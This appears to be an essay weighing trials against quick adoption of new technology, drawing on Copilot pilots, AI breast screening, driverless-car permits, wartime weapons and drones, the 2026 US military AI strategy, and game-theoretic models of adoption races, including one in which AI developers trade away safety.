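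The department could have gathered that evidence cheaply by using a lottery. Suppose 1,000 caseworkers want Copilot, and a randomly chosen half get it now while the others wait three months. If caseworkers close an average of 50 cases a month, with a standard deviation of 15, comparing the two groups' totals for one month would have about a 75% chance of detecting a 5% increase. Nobody would lose much by waiting, and the department could compare the measured gain with the price.

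Each body's later purchases are harder to establish than its trial findings. A five-year pricing agreement between the government and Microsoft began in November 2024, during the cross-government trial of Copilot. It let public bodies buy Copilot without committing them to do so, which is a reasonable use of a framework agreement. But the trial's stated objective was to understand Copilot's value, and almost any result would have met it. The trial had no pass mark, so outsiders can't tell whether its findings changed any orders.

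### Breast screening

Wrongly adopting or rejecting AI for breast screening can lead to deaths. Many European programmes have two radiologists read every scan, and radiologists are scarce. AI that read scans as well as a person could reduce their workload. If it missed cancers, though, the harm could go unnoticed at first, because a woman wrongly given a clear result may not learn of the mistake for two years.

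Swedish researchers tested AI-supported breast screening in MASAI, a randomised trial of 105,934 women from April 2021 to December 2022. For half the women, two radiologists read each scan as usual. For the other half, software first gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10, with the software marking suspicious areas.

| Result | With AI | Usual double reading |
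|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

In the first results, AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers and cut the reading work by 44%. A hurried buyer could have relied on these figures alone, but finding more cancers isn't always better. Some grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm, and women have unnecessary surgery to remove them. A harder test is the number of interval cancers, which are found between screenings and include those the radiologists missed. If the extra detections matter, interval cancers should at least not rise.

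In results published in early 2026, the AI group had 82 interval cancers and the other group had 93, a ratio of 0.88. The researchers had decided beforehand that AI-supported screening would count as no worse if the top of the 95% confidence interval was below a 20% increase in interval cancers. The confidence interval ran from a fall of 35% to a rise of 18%, so AI-supported screening narrowly met the standard. The trial showed that AI is unlikely to be much worse on this measure, but did not establish that it is better.

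MASAI also tested only one product, with radiologists in Sweden. Results could differ at a hospital with other scanners, patients and staff, or with a new version of the software.

Screening authorities have responded at different speeds. A Stockholm hospital made AI one of its two mammogram readers in 2023, after a different Swedish trial and well before MASAI's final result. The British committee that advises on screening judged the evidence insufficient in 2021. In February 2025 the government announced its own trial, EDITH, which involves nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites and has £11 million of public money.

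There is still reason to run EDITH after a trial of 100,000 women. Interval cancers are rare, so at the Swedish rates a trial would need about 1.2 million women to have an 80% chance of confirming a 12% fall in them. British women wait three years between screenings, longer than Swedish women, so more interval cancers appear and a British trial needs fewer participants. Britain also needs to know how AI performs with British equipment and the longer gap. However, the full results won't be available until at least three years after the last woman's scan.

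### Driverless cars

California has put driverless cars through stages since before anyone sold a ride in one.

| Stage | Who decides | What the company may do |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | Department of Motor Vehicles | Use public roads with a trained person at the wheel |
| Driverless testing | Department of Motor Vehicles | Drive with nobody at the wheel |
| Deployment | Department of Motor Vehicles | Offer the cars for public use in approved areas and conditions |
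| Passenger service | Public Utilities Commission, under separate permits | Carry passengers and, with the final permit, charge them |

The stages are necessary because no trial before deployment could prove that the cars are safe enough. Americans die on the roads at a rate of about 1.2 per 100 million miles. If a car's death rate is λ per mile, the chance of driving m miles without a death is

e^(−λm)

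and this falls to 5% when m is about 3/λ. A company would therefore have to drive 250 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its cars are no deadlier than human drivers. A test fleet of 100 cars, each covering 50,000 miles a year, would need 50 years. Regulators have to let companies learn from limited use and be ready to take permission away.

In 2023 California regulators gave Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, permission to run a commercial driverless taxi service in San Francisco, then took it away within three months. On 10 August the Public Utilities Commission allowed Cruise and its rival Waymo to charge for driverless rides across the city at any hour. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the Department of Motor Vehicles had the company halve its fleet. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of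 a Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented information about their safety.

Cruise withdrew its driverless cars from every American city that week. In 2024 it admitted to giving federal investigators a false report about the accident, and that December General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis.

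The permits limited the damage because Cruise had only several hundred cars and its passengers could take a taxi. They were less useful as a source of evidence because the department depended heavily on the company's own account of its tests and accidents, and Cruise's account was wrong when it mattered most. A regulator needs its own access to recordings, and the penalty for withholding them must exceed what a company could gain by hiding a bad result.

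Waymo kept its permits and expanded. In February 2026 it said it was giving more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. Its researchers report about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Waymo chose this comparison itself, although it publishes its crash data and outside reviewers have examined the method.

Some faults appeared only at this larger scale. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because cars had driven past stopped school buses in Texas. Later that month a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco, and many Waymo cars stopped and blocked the streets. Hundreds of cars stopping at once can delay an ambulance, even if one stopping alone would be harmless. Neither fault was likely to show up in a small test fleet, which is a reason for regulators to keep the authority to shrink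 a service even after granting the last permit.

### Pilots that never end

Civil organisations also make the opposite mistake of continuing to pilot a system without ever deciding whether to adopt it. The British action plan found that successful uses of AI in the public sector were often small and isolated. An earlier survey of 87 public bodies by the National Audit Office, which audits government spending, found that 37% had deployed AI, usually for one or two purposes, while 70% were piloting or planning it. Many of those pilots were recent and some were right to end, so the survey can't show how many good systems were held up at the pilot stage.

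When a pilot neither ends nor leads to full use, the likely causes are ordinary. Pilots usually draw on an innovation budget, while a roll-out needs money from an operating budget that managers set a year earlier. The team that ran the pilot often has no authority over the departments that would have to change their work. Under M-25-21, a pilot is also exempt from the minimum practices, so an agency that moves from a pilot to full use takes on more paperwork. People can also avoid admitting that a pilot failed by letting it continue.

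Slow evaluation makes this worse. The Department for Business and Trade's Copilot pilot finished in December 2024, and staff who had grown used to the software needed an answer in January. The evaluation ran until March 2025, and the department published its report, *Microsoft 365 Copilot pilot* (2025), on 28 August, when the findings described software that was at least eight months old.

A pilot has no value of information if no one acts on its results, however good the data. It also costs more than it appears to, because no budget records the savings missed while a decision is delayed. Suppose a scan-reading system would save a region £2 million a year across 20 hospitals but is on trial in only one. Each year without a decision costs the region £1.9 million in missed savings at the other 19.

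The remedy is to set the decision date before the pilot begins and reserve money for a roll-out in case the system passes. The hospital board might agree in January to decide on 1 October, name the person who will decide, and set aside the first year's cost of a roll-out. The evaluators then know when they have to report and can choose measures that will produce results in time. The board also has to choose what happens if the date passes without a decision. Ending the pilot is the better default for most systems, because continuing would reward delay. If patients already depend on the system, the board could instead allow one short extension and record the reason.

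Reserved money sits idle for months, and people who know it is there will want the system to pass. The board can reduce both problems by naming the next-best use in advance, such as two more radiographers, and by leaving the money with the finance director instead of the project team. If the system fails, the money then goes to something other staff want. Britain's proposed central fund for scaling successful pilots would work in much the same way nationally, provided it also publishes the pilots it turns down.

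### The patients who wait

Doctors and suppliers sometimes object that testing itself does harm because, if AI finds more cancers, every month of waiting leaves some women with tumours it would have spotted. Britain screens about two million women a year. If AI-supported reading found an extra 1.4 cancers per 1,000 women there, as it did in the MASAI trial, a year's delay would mean about 2,800 later diagnoses. Some of those cancers would never have done harm, but for other women a later diagnosis means harsher treatment or death.

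However, those figures exist only because somebody ran the trial, and American breast screening shows what can happen without one. Regulators approved an earlier generation of computer-aided detection for mammograms in 1998, Medicare began paying extra for it soon afterwards, and within a decade most American clinics used it. The software's early results had also looked promising, but in 2015 a study of more than 600,000 mammograms found that radiologists were no more accurate with it than without it. By then the country was spending about $400 million a year on it.

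A randomised trial also withholds less than the objection assumes. In MASAI, about 53,000 Swedish women had AI-supported screening, and the others received the same care as before. When there are too few licences or trained staff, some people have to wait with or without a trial, and a lottery is at least as fair as giving priority to the hospital that asked first.

The objection becomes stronger as evidence accumulates. After MASAI's results, keeping AI away from British women solely because EDITH is unfinished is harder to justify than it was in 2021. One answer is to introduce the system at every screening centre, with the centres starting in random order. If 30 centres start in six groups, one every three months, the last group starts after 15 months and the average wait is seven and a half months. Meanwhile, researchers can compare centres that have started with centres that haven't.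 Detection and workload results come in quickly, and the health service can halt the roll-out if they are bad. Interval cancers would still take years to count, and by then every centre would have AI, so the comparison would be weaker than EDITH's. Whether earlier access justifies a weaker comparison depends on how many of the extra cancers found with AI are life-threatening, which MASAI's results don't yet show.

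The standard should also depend on the care patients get now. A British woman who goes without AI still has her scan read by two trained readers. In a region with no radiologist, a scan may go unread for months. A health service there could reasonably start using a system with weaker evidence while it collects better evidence.

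## How war changes the case for waiting

A region without radiologists can accept weaker evidence because its patients have little to lose by trying something new. Soldiers under attack are often in the same position, which is a good argument for shortening a trial. But war also changes the decision in other ways, some of which make a trial more valuable.

| What war changes | Effect on the case for waiting |
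|---|---|
| Delay costs lives | Weakens it, especially for long trials |
| Combat supplies test data | Weakens it, if the first batch is small and somebody records the failures |
| The enemy adapts, so results age | Weakens it for long trials, but also weakens the case for large orders |
| Faults can kill the user | Strengthens it |
| First use may reveal the weapon | Strengthens it, because surprise can't be recovered |

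In the ministry's example, a trial that can give wrong results was worth waiting for if the delay cost less than about 215 million, or a little over two years of benefit. If the same 900 million of benefit came from three years of fighting, each year of delay would cost 300 million, and waiting would be worthwhile only if it took less than nine months. A three-month trial would still be justified, since waiting for it would be worth about 116 million, compared with 40 million for committing at once.

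Suppose that useless drones would also get soldiers killed, and that the ministry counts those deaths as a further loss of 300 million. Committing at once would then lose 80 million on average, while waiting for the three-month trial would still be worth about 92 million.

An enemy can quickly make a good trial result out of date. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, told Congress in 2024 that the Excalibur, a satellite-guided artillery shell, hit 70% of its targets when Ukraine first used it but only 6% six weeks later, after the Russians had adapted their jamming. A trial in the first week would have produced an accurate result that was useless two months later. But a buyer who had skipped the trial and ordered ten years' supply would have been worse off. When the enemy adapts this fast, the buyer needs short, frequent trials and small orders.

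### The Mark 14 torpedo

American submarines went to war in December 1941 with the Mark 14 torpedo, which had several serious faults. It carried a secret magnetic device meant to set it off beneath a ship's keel, where a hull is weakest. According to *Mark XIV Torpedo Case Study* (Matthews, 2011), the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance put the torpedo into production after two live shots, one of which failed.

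Cox (2017), in *Torpedo Versus Torpedo*, adds that before the war the Navy never fired a production torpedo at a real target. It fired exercise torpedoes that carried a camera in place of the magnetic sensor, and counted each pass under a ship as a success. According to Invention & Technology's *Hit Or Miss*, the bureau filled the test warheads with water to reuse them. So the tests didn't show how a torpedo loaded with explosive would run.

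The bureau was short of money and torpedoes, and each torpedo cost about $160,000 in today's dollars. But a few live shots would have been enough to expose the fault. If one torpedo in three fails to explode when it hits a ship, ten shots have a 98% chance of producing at least one dud. Those ten shots would have cost about $1.6 million.

Combat supplied plenty of data but no clear answer about why torpedoes were failing. On 24 December 1941 the submarine *Sargo* fired 12 torpedoes at four targets and hit nothing. In January the bureau sent a team to Pearl Harbor, and the team blamed the crews without testing the torpedoes further. By June 1942 submarines had fired more than 800 torpedoes, about a year's production.

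The crews could not see what happened under water, and one fault could keep them from noticing another. If a torpedo ran too deep to hit the ship, nobody could tell that its contact exploder was also faulty. Commanders also overestimated their successes. Defense Media Network's *The Mark 14 Torpedo Scandal* reports that American submarines in the Pacific fired 1,442 torpedoes in 1942 and claimed to have sunk 211 ships. Post-war analysis of Japanese records reduced that number to 109, so sinking a ship took about 13 torpedoes, when commanders thought it took seven.

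Simple tests settled questions about the Mark 14 torpedo that months of fighting had not. In June 1942 Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood had torpedoes fired through fishing nets off Western Australia. Two set to run at 10 feet cut the net at 25 and 18 feet. In August the Bureau of Ordnance accepted that the Mark 14 ran about 10 feet too deep. Crews then set their torpedoes shallower, and many of these exploded too early. Admiral Chester Nimitz had the magnetic exploder switched off on 24 June 1943, which revealed that the contact exploder often failed too. On 31 August the Navy fired three torpedoes at underwater cliffs in Hawaii. The third did not explode, so a diver recovered it, and engineers found that a direct hit crushed one of its parts. The first submarine with a full load of corrected torpedoes left Pearl Harbor on 30 September 1943, according to the Naval Submarine League.

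In December 1941, the Navy's better choice was to issue the Mark 14 and test it at the same time, rather than keep it ashore until 1943. Its submarines needed some torpedo, and even the faulty one sank ships. It would have been better still to test it in the 1930s, when delay would have done little harm. Japan did this with its own long-range torpedo, which it developed from the early 1920s to 1935 and fired repeatedly at real ships. Cox credits those tests with making it reliable.

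### The proximity fuze

The proximity fuze was a small radio in an anti-aircraft shell that set off the shell near an aircraft. American scientists began work on it in August 1940. The Naval Historical Center's *Radio Proximity (VT) Fuzes* and Johns Hopkins APL's *APL and the VT Fuze* show that the programme had gates much like those in a staged contract.

| Date | Result | What followed |
|---|---|---|
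| January 1942 | Slightly more than half the fuzes worked | A development contract with a manufacturer |
| August 1942 | A cruiser destroyed all three target drones on the first day | Full production from September |
| October 1942 | The factory made 500 fuzes a day, and the Navy flew 10% back for testing | A first shipment of 5,000 shells to the Pacific |
| January 1943 | A cruiser shot down a Japanese aircraft | Wider use at sea |

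The programme set a much stricter standard for dangerous failures than for duds. A fuze that failed to go off wasted one shell, so a 50% success rate was enough to bring in a manufacturer. But a shell that exploded as it left the gun could kill the crew, so the developers allowed no more than one such burst in a million rounds. Nobody could prove this by firing shells, because it would have taken about 3 million rounds without a burst. The engineers relied on separate safety switches, which they checked by spinning and X-raying samples. A ministry could do the same for AI-guided drones, accepting a modest hit rate but setting a far stricter limit on attacks on its own troops.

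At the end of the war, the fuze still worked only 70 to 80% of the time when new, but in anti-aircraft fire it was about three times as effective as the older fuzes that exploded after a set time.

The Allies also restricted where their forces could use the fuze. They allowed it at sea first, because a shell that failed to explode would sink, and the enemy could not recover it to copy or jam the fuze. They approved its use on land only in late 1944 (October according to Invention & Technology's *Deadly Accuracy*, December according to the Naval Historical Center). The US Army had asked for a million fuzes in September 1942, but a model small and simple enough for its field guns went into production only in September 1943. The restriction therefore kept the fuze from the Army's gunners for about 15 months at most.

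The Germans collected fragments during the Battle of the Bulge that winter but could not reconstruct the fuze before the war ended. According to Flight Journal, an intelligence estimate in February 1945 was that Germany would need at least six months to put a copy into production. By that estimate, German gunners might have had copies to use against Allied bombers by the spring of 1944 if the Allies had used the fuze on land as soon as the Army had it. But withholding it left soldiers in Italy without a weapon that could have helped them, and no trial could have shown commanders which choice would lead to the larger loss.

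### Tanks on the Somme

Britain faced the same problem with its first tanks. After trials of a prototype called "Mother", the government ordered 100 on 12 February 1916, according to the National Army Museum. By 15 September the army had 49 in France. General Douglas Haig used them in an attack on the Somme, but about a third never reached the starting line.

Ernest Swinton, the colonel who had done much to create the tank, had warned against using it in "driblets". According to the journalist Charles Repington, quoted in Spartacus Educational's *Tank Development*, Winston Churchill wanted to wait for about a thousand tanks and win a great battle by surprise. Cooper's *Haig's War Diaries*, an account favourable to Haig, reports that William Robertson, the head of the army, privately called the tanks a "somewhat desperate innovation".

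The Spectator (1956) defended Haig by arguing that the German defences seemed close to breaking, so headquarters could hardly have held back any weapon. OUPblog describes another argument in his defence, that nobody yet knew how to use tanks alongside infantry and artillery, and only experience could teach commanders how. Most of Haig's immediate subordinates had not heard of tanks until a month before the attack.

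Early use seems to have done less harm than Churchill feared. On 20 November 1917, fourteen months after tanks were first used on the Somme, Britain sent 476 of them into battle at Cambrai and still surprised the Germans. The attack broke through on the first day, though a German counter-attack later recovered much of the ground. Nobody can know whether a first attack with a thousand tanks would have achieved more.

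The defenders are right that the army learned things in battle that no exercise could have shown, but many tanks simply broke down. Even at Cambrai, 71 tanks broke down on the first day, more than the 65 the enemy knocked out. The army could have learned about worn engines and tracks on a training ground in England without showing the Germans anything. A ministry that wants to send a secret drone into battle early should first work out which questions it can settle on a test range and which require facing an enemy.

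### Mine-resistant vehicles for Iraq

In February 2005 Marine commanders in western Iraq urgently requested 1,169 mine-resistant vehicles, whose V-shaped hulls deflect the blast of a bomb under the road. Roadside bombs were then the main cause of death among American troops. South Africa had built such vehicles for decades, but Marine headquarters preferred to send armoured Humvees. In 2008 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the headquarters officials had neither planned how to meet the request nor sought money for it. Franz Gayl, a civilian science adviser to the Marines, concluded the same year that the delay had left hundreds of marines dead or injured.

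This is a powerful example of the harm delay can do, but it is weak evidence against trials, because the delay came from a request stalling in an office, not from a trial.

Once the Pentagon decided to act, it tested and bought mine-resistant vehicles at the same time. In January 2007 it signed contracts with nine companies, and in May Robert Gates, the defense secretary, made the vehicles its top purchasing priority. GAO later found that the programme used only proven technology, promised to buy at least four vehicles from each company, and based further orders on successive rounds of tests. In June the Marines cancelled one company's order for 100 because its vehicle fell short. By July 2009 the companies had built more than 16,000 vehicles. So a test requirement can stop the purchase of a poor product during a war without stopping the whole programme.

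The number of lives the vehicles saved is disputed. The economists Chris Rohlfs and Ryan Sullivan compared casualties in Army units that used different vehicles. They found that moderately armoured vehicles saved lives compared with light ones, but that the heavier mine-resistant vehicles did no measurably better than the moderately armoured ones. Such comparisons are difficult because the fighting changed as the vehicles arrived. But if the economists are right, the Marine officials' preference for armoured Humvees was more reasonable than it looked, and their mistake was leaving the request unanswered.

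### What urgent procurement keeps

Many armed forces have a faster procedure for meeting needs that arise during a war. The US military's procedure is meant to deliver equipment in less than two years. Britain uses its version, called an urgent operational requirement, to buy equipment for a particular operation, and decides later whether to keep the equipment permanently.

An American law of 2002 on rapid acquisition shows which parts of testing such a procedure can drop. As first written, it allowed the Pentagon to deploy equipment that fell short of its original requirements, and a known fault could not block deployment by itself. But it kept four safeguards:

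- The equipment had to go through a shorter operational assessment, under rules set by the Pentagon's test director.
- Whoever decided on deployment had to know about any faults found.
- Testers had access to records from the field so that they could finish their evaluation.
- The Pentagon could buy no more than the small batch that normally comes before full production.

The last two, field records and a limit on quantity, matter most for a staged commitment. Without field records, the postponed test may never happen, because the soldiers already have the equipment and nobody wants to reconsider the purchase. An urgent purchase can also grow into the whole order if its quantity isn't limited.

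Even a very short test can be worthwhile. During the war in Iraq, police at checkpoints searched cars with the ADE 651, a British device that was sold as an explosives detector but couldn't detect anything. Iraq spent tens of millions of dollars on it, and a British court jailed the seller in 2013. In an afternoon, testers could have hidden explosives in one of ten closed boxes, asked an operator to find them, and repeated the test twice. A useless device would have had a one in a thousand chance of being right all three times.

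### How Ukraine buys from front-line results

Ukraine has gone furthest in using combat as a test. Many of its units choose some of their own drones, and manufacturers' engineers stay in touch with the crews who fly them. When Russian jammers block a frequency, a company can change the radio in its next batch. The state has also shortened its approval process for new drones, though it still checks them before buying in quantity.

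Since 2024 Ukraine has also run a scheme in which drone units upload video of their strikes and earn points for each hit that officials confirm. They can spend the points on more equipment through an online market run by Brave1, the government's defence technology agency. This moves money towards products that crews believe in, without a central committee having to choose them.

But the scheme counts only hits. If one drone scores 100 hits in 200 flights and another needs 1,000 flights to do the same, both earn the same points. Units have some reason to avoid the worse drone because they run out of drones sooner when they use it, but its maker doesn't learn why 900 flights failed. The points may also lead crews to choose targets that are easy to film. Ukraine would learn more if units also logged every launch, with the software version and the reason for each failure.

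AI guidance appears to make drones much more accurate, but armies had little of it in use. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research organisation, reported in 2025 that drones able to guide themselves raised hit rates from 10–20% to 70–80%. That would cut the number of drones needed for each target from eight or nine to one or two. These figures are rough estimates, not results from a controlled trial, and crews may have used the better drones on easier missions. In 2024 Ukraine bought about 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, when it was making around 2 million drones a year. In August 2026, *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a study based partly on interviews with members of the Ukrainian forces, still found that autonomous drones needed a lot of help from their pilots.

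A country at peace can copy some of Ukraine's methods. It can give units small budgets of their own, order in small batches, and require radios and software that engineers can replace quickly. It can also use test results from Ukraine, where Brave1 began inviting foreign companies in 2025 to send products for testing at the front. These results are useful evidence, but they apply only to the version that Ukraine flew, so Germany's own versions of the HX-2 still needed a full trial.

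A peacetime army can't collect as much data as Ukraine does. If Ukraine used 2 million drones a year, it would match the ministry's 20 trial shots in about five minutes. A peacetime army has to get more from each flight by planning it as a controlled test. It also can't reproduce the enemy Ukraine faces, and a drone tuned to this month's Russian jamming may be useless against another opponent in five years. Ukraine uses most drones soon after it buys them, so it has less need to test how they survive long storage, which a peacetime buyer has to know.

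A peacetime army also doesn't have the same reason to accept failures. A Ukrainian crew may welcome a drone that fails four times in five if the alternative is no drone. The ministry's soldiers lose much less by waiting three months.

### The American AI strategy of January 2026

Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, wants his department to act as if it were already at war. The AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January calls military AI a race in which "speed wins". Hegseth's sentence about the risks of "imperfect alignment", quoted earlier, comes from the same passage. He doesn't define alignment, which in AI research usually means that a system does what its makers intend. He may instead have meant agreement between offices, but if he meant the technical sense, he was accepting a risk he had not measured.

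The strategy sets several deadlines:

| Requirement | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Each service and major command names at least three further AI projects to speed up | 30 days |
| Users first demonstrate seven leading projects | Six months |
| The latest AI models reach the forces | Within 30 days of public release |

Hegseth made the last of these a primary criterion for buying models. He also listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" to eliminate. A board that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by law, so it can't cancel the operational tests that Congress requires for major weapons. But many testing rules come from the department itself. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) describes one that requires test data to be independent of the supplier's training data. The board could apparently waive that rule, although a high test score might mean very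 little without it.

Courtney, a Navy officer, also doubts that the department can meet the 30-day deadline. The services routinely take three to six months or longer to authorise software on their networks, and approval by one service doesn't bind another. He proposes a standing, tiered certification process, because the new board only handles obstacles case by case after they arise. Congress had also asked for more structure in the defence act, signed three weeks before the strategy, by ordering a team to write standards for the performance and testing of AI models.

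The department has a case for hurrying. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research, argues that it has long used too little AI. A year-old model may be much worse than the one an enemy can download. Parts of the strategy would also make mistakes easier to correct. It requires components that other suppliers can replace, and it calls for small teams to compete and get feedback from users within days. It requires measures of usage and "mission impact" as well as speed, so Inkstick's complaint that it measures only adoption is not quite fair.

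Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, agrees with much of this. He warns that once a major war begins, it may be too late to build factories and retrain the forces. But he wants the department to modernise testing rather than eliminate it, because deep cuts to it could endanger soldiers and make them less willing to use AI. The cuts to the Pentagon's test office make modernising testing harder.

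The strategy's main weakness is that it gives every use the same deadline. A new model that drafts office letters can reasonably go into service after a week of checks, because staff can correct its mistakes and return to the old model. A new model that chooses targets needs a full trial, which may take more than 30 days. Hegseth could keep his deadline for the first kind of use and let testers set the date for the second. He also ignores the main advantage of peace when he argues for acting as if at war. In peacetime, the department can still find faults before anyone's life depends on the system.

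### Checking a claim of urgency

Before it cancels a trial to save time, the ministry should ask how much earlier the drones would arrive without it. The time saved is often much less than the length of the trial, because other work takes longer. Suppose the supplier needs eight months to build its production line, six months to obtain motors and batteries, and five months to train instructors, and can start all three now.

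| Plan | First production drone | Delay caused by the trial |
|---|---|---|
| No trial | Month 8 | None |
| Three-month trial while the supplier prepares | Month 8 | None |
| Ten-month trial while the supplier prepares | Month 10 | Two months |
| Three-month trial, with all preparation afterwards | Month 11 | Three months |

In the second plan, the ministry has the trial result five months before the first drone could leave the factory, so cancelling the trial would save no time. In the last plan, the trial does cause a delay, but the ministry can remove that delay by agreeing to cover part of the supplier's loss if the drones fail. Three months are worth 75 million in the wartime example, so paying for this cover could easily make sense.

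Production often took longer than trials in the wartime cases too. Seven months after the government ordered 100 tanks, fewer than half were ready for battle in France. The proximity fuze needed tiny radio valves tough enough to survive being fired from a gun. Johns Hopkins APL describes several manufacturers that could make them, but one never got beyond laboratory quantities and another never made more than 4,000 a day. The main supplier eventually reached 260,000 a day. In the American drone contests, shortages of motors and other parts probably delayed deliveries after the Pentagon had chosen the winners. Steckler expects the same problem in a larger war, since alternatives to many Chinese drone parts don't yet exist.

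Sometimes the trial itself causes the delay. Software needs no factory, so a hospital or an army might be able to use it immediately, but the only test range may have a six-month queue, or there may be too few testers. In that case, the ministry should limit the trial to the questions that could change its decision, pay for more testers, or release a small batch while the trial continues. If the software also needs network approval, the ministry can run the trial while it waits for that approval.

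Anyone who wants to skip the trial should have to produce a dated plan showing every step until trained soldiers have working drones. The ministry can then see which step finishes last and fund that step first. If officials want to cancel a three-month trial but haven't ordered batteries that take six months to arrive, they should order the batteries now and run the trial while they wait.

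## Competition between states and between companies

A plan with dates shows how long a trial would delay the ministry's drones, but how much that delay matters also depends on what rivals do in the meantime. If the neighbouring state buys AI-guided drones while the ministry is still testing, the ministry's soldiers may have to face them without similar drones. A company that spends three months testing a new model may find that its customers have signed with a competitor. Rival states or companies may each commit early because they expect the other to, even when both would do better to wait.

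### Why rivals move early

Economists have studied this problem in companies adopting new machines. Reinganum's *On the diffusion of new technology* (1981) models two firms that learn of a cost-cutting invention. The first to adopt it makes large profits at the other's expense, but adoption gets cheaper with time, so both also have a reason to wait. Each firm commits to an adoption date at the start, and one ends up adopting early and the other late.

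*Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) models firms that can watch each other and respond. Suppose being first is very profitable and one firm plans to adopt in June. The other does better by adopting in May, so the first moves to April. The dates keep getting earlier until the leader adopts so early, and pays so much for it, that it ends up no better off than the follower.

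But if the gain from going first is small enough, both firms can wait and adopt together later, which is the best outcome they can share. Neither adopts early, because the other would follow at once and the lead would not last.

Uncertainty can also help both sides wait. *Preemption and Rent Dissipation with Multiple Investments* studies two firms that add capacity in a market with unpredictable growth. If demand swings widely enough, the only stable outcome is that both invest at the same time, on the date best for society.

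The value of a head start depends on whether the firm behind can overtake. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues show in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that even a tiny lead can make a rival give up if the rival can't leapfrog the leader. Leading makers of small drones are easy to overtake. Skycutter, the clear winner of the first American drone contest, came fourth at long range six months later. A state that falls six months behind in such a market can still catch up, so it has less reason to panic.

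### Two ministries with the same choice

Suppose the neighbouring state has the same offer as the ministry, with the same 0.6 chance that the drones work. Each can commit now or wait a year for the imperfect trial. If both wait, neither gains a lead, and each can expect 156. If the ministry waits while the neighbour commits, working drones are worth 280 less to the ministry. Waiting is then worth 156 − 0.54 × 280, or about 5.

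| The ministry's choice | Neighbour waits | Neighbour commits |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the trial | 156 | 5 |
| Commit now | 40 | 40 |
| Commit now, if being first adds 250 to the value of working drones | 190 | 40 |
| Order 10% now, delay loss halved | 142 | 74 |

With only the first two choices, both waiting and both committing are stable. If both wait, a ministry that committed alone would drop from 156 to 40. If both commit, a ministry that switched to waiting would drop from 40 to 5. So the two states can end up with the worse outcome, both committing, only because each expects the other to commit.

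If p is the chance that the neighbour waits, the ministry should wait when

156p + 5(1 − p) > 40

which is true when p is at least about 23%. An official who says that the neighbour will probably buy anyway hasn't yet made the case for committing. He would have to be more than 77% sure.

That figure assumes that delay is harmless when both sides wait. If delay still costs each side 100, waiting together is worth 102. A ministry that waited while its neighbour committed would then be so far behind that it shouldn't order even if the prototype passed, and it would lose the 20 it paid for the trial. Under this assumption, the ministry should wait only if the neighbour is at least 49% likely to wait too.

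Suppose that being first makes working drones more valuable, perhaps because the leader can seize territory. Once this bonus exceeds about 193, committing alone is worth more than the 156 each side gets if both wait, so committing is best whatever the neighbour does. Both sides then commit and get only 40 each. Trust can't solve this, because even a ministry that was certain its neighbour would wait would gain by committing. For both to wait, something has to reduce the reward for committing alone.

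A quick response can deter the neighbour from breaking ranks. Suppose a full year's lead is worth a bonus of 300 and builds up evenly. If the ministry notices the neighbour's order and places its own within a month, the neighbour's lead is worth only 25. The neighbour then gets 55 for breaking ranks, compared with 156 for waiting. The threat to respond is believable because ordering a month late is worth about 26 to the ministry, while finishing the trial is worth 5. But deterrence fails if the neighbour can order in secret.

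The ministry can also make itself less dependent on the neighbour. If it could get an equally accurate result in two months, it would lose only a sixth of the 280, and waiting would be worth about 131 even if the neighbour committed. Or it could order a tranche that keeps the production line ready. If being first carries no bonus and the tranche halves the loss from the neighbour's lead, as it halved the delay loss earlier, the tranche is worth more than full commitment in both columns of the table. Waiting without a tranche is better only if the neighbour is at least 84% likely to wait. The neighbour might mistake the tranche for the start of a full order, so the ministry should publish its size and the condition for buying more.

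### When cutting corners wins the race

Developers can also get ahead by taking fewer safety precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that is equally bad for every team. Enmity, e, measures how much teams mind losing, from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

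Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing to a successful rival is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/µ. It also adds a risk of ε in the one case in n that it would have won anyway. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the added risk, which happens at

s = µ/(en)

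or at complete safety if that formula gives more than 1. More rivals and more enmity both lower safety. A high µ, which means that skill matters more than risk-taking, raises it.

The paper also gives formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 2, the chance of disaster is as follows.

| What the teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
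|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 19% | 67% | 44% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 23% | 67% | 45% |

Knowing more makes the race more dangerous, because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, knows it can win only by taking risks, while a team without this information has no particular reason to take them. More rivals don't always raise the danger. If skill matters much more than risk-taking and teams know only their own capability, a larger field makes it more likely that a strong team wins without needing to take risks.

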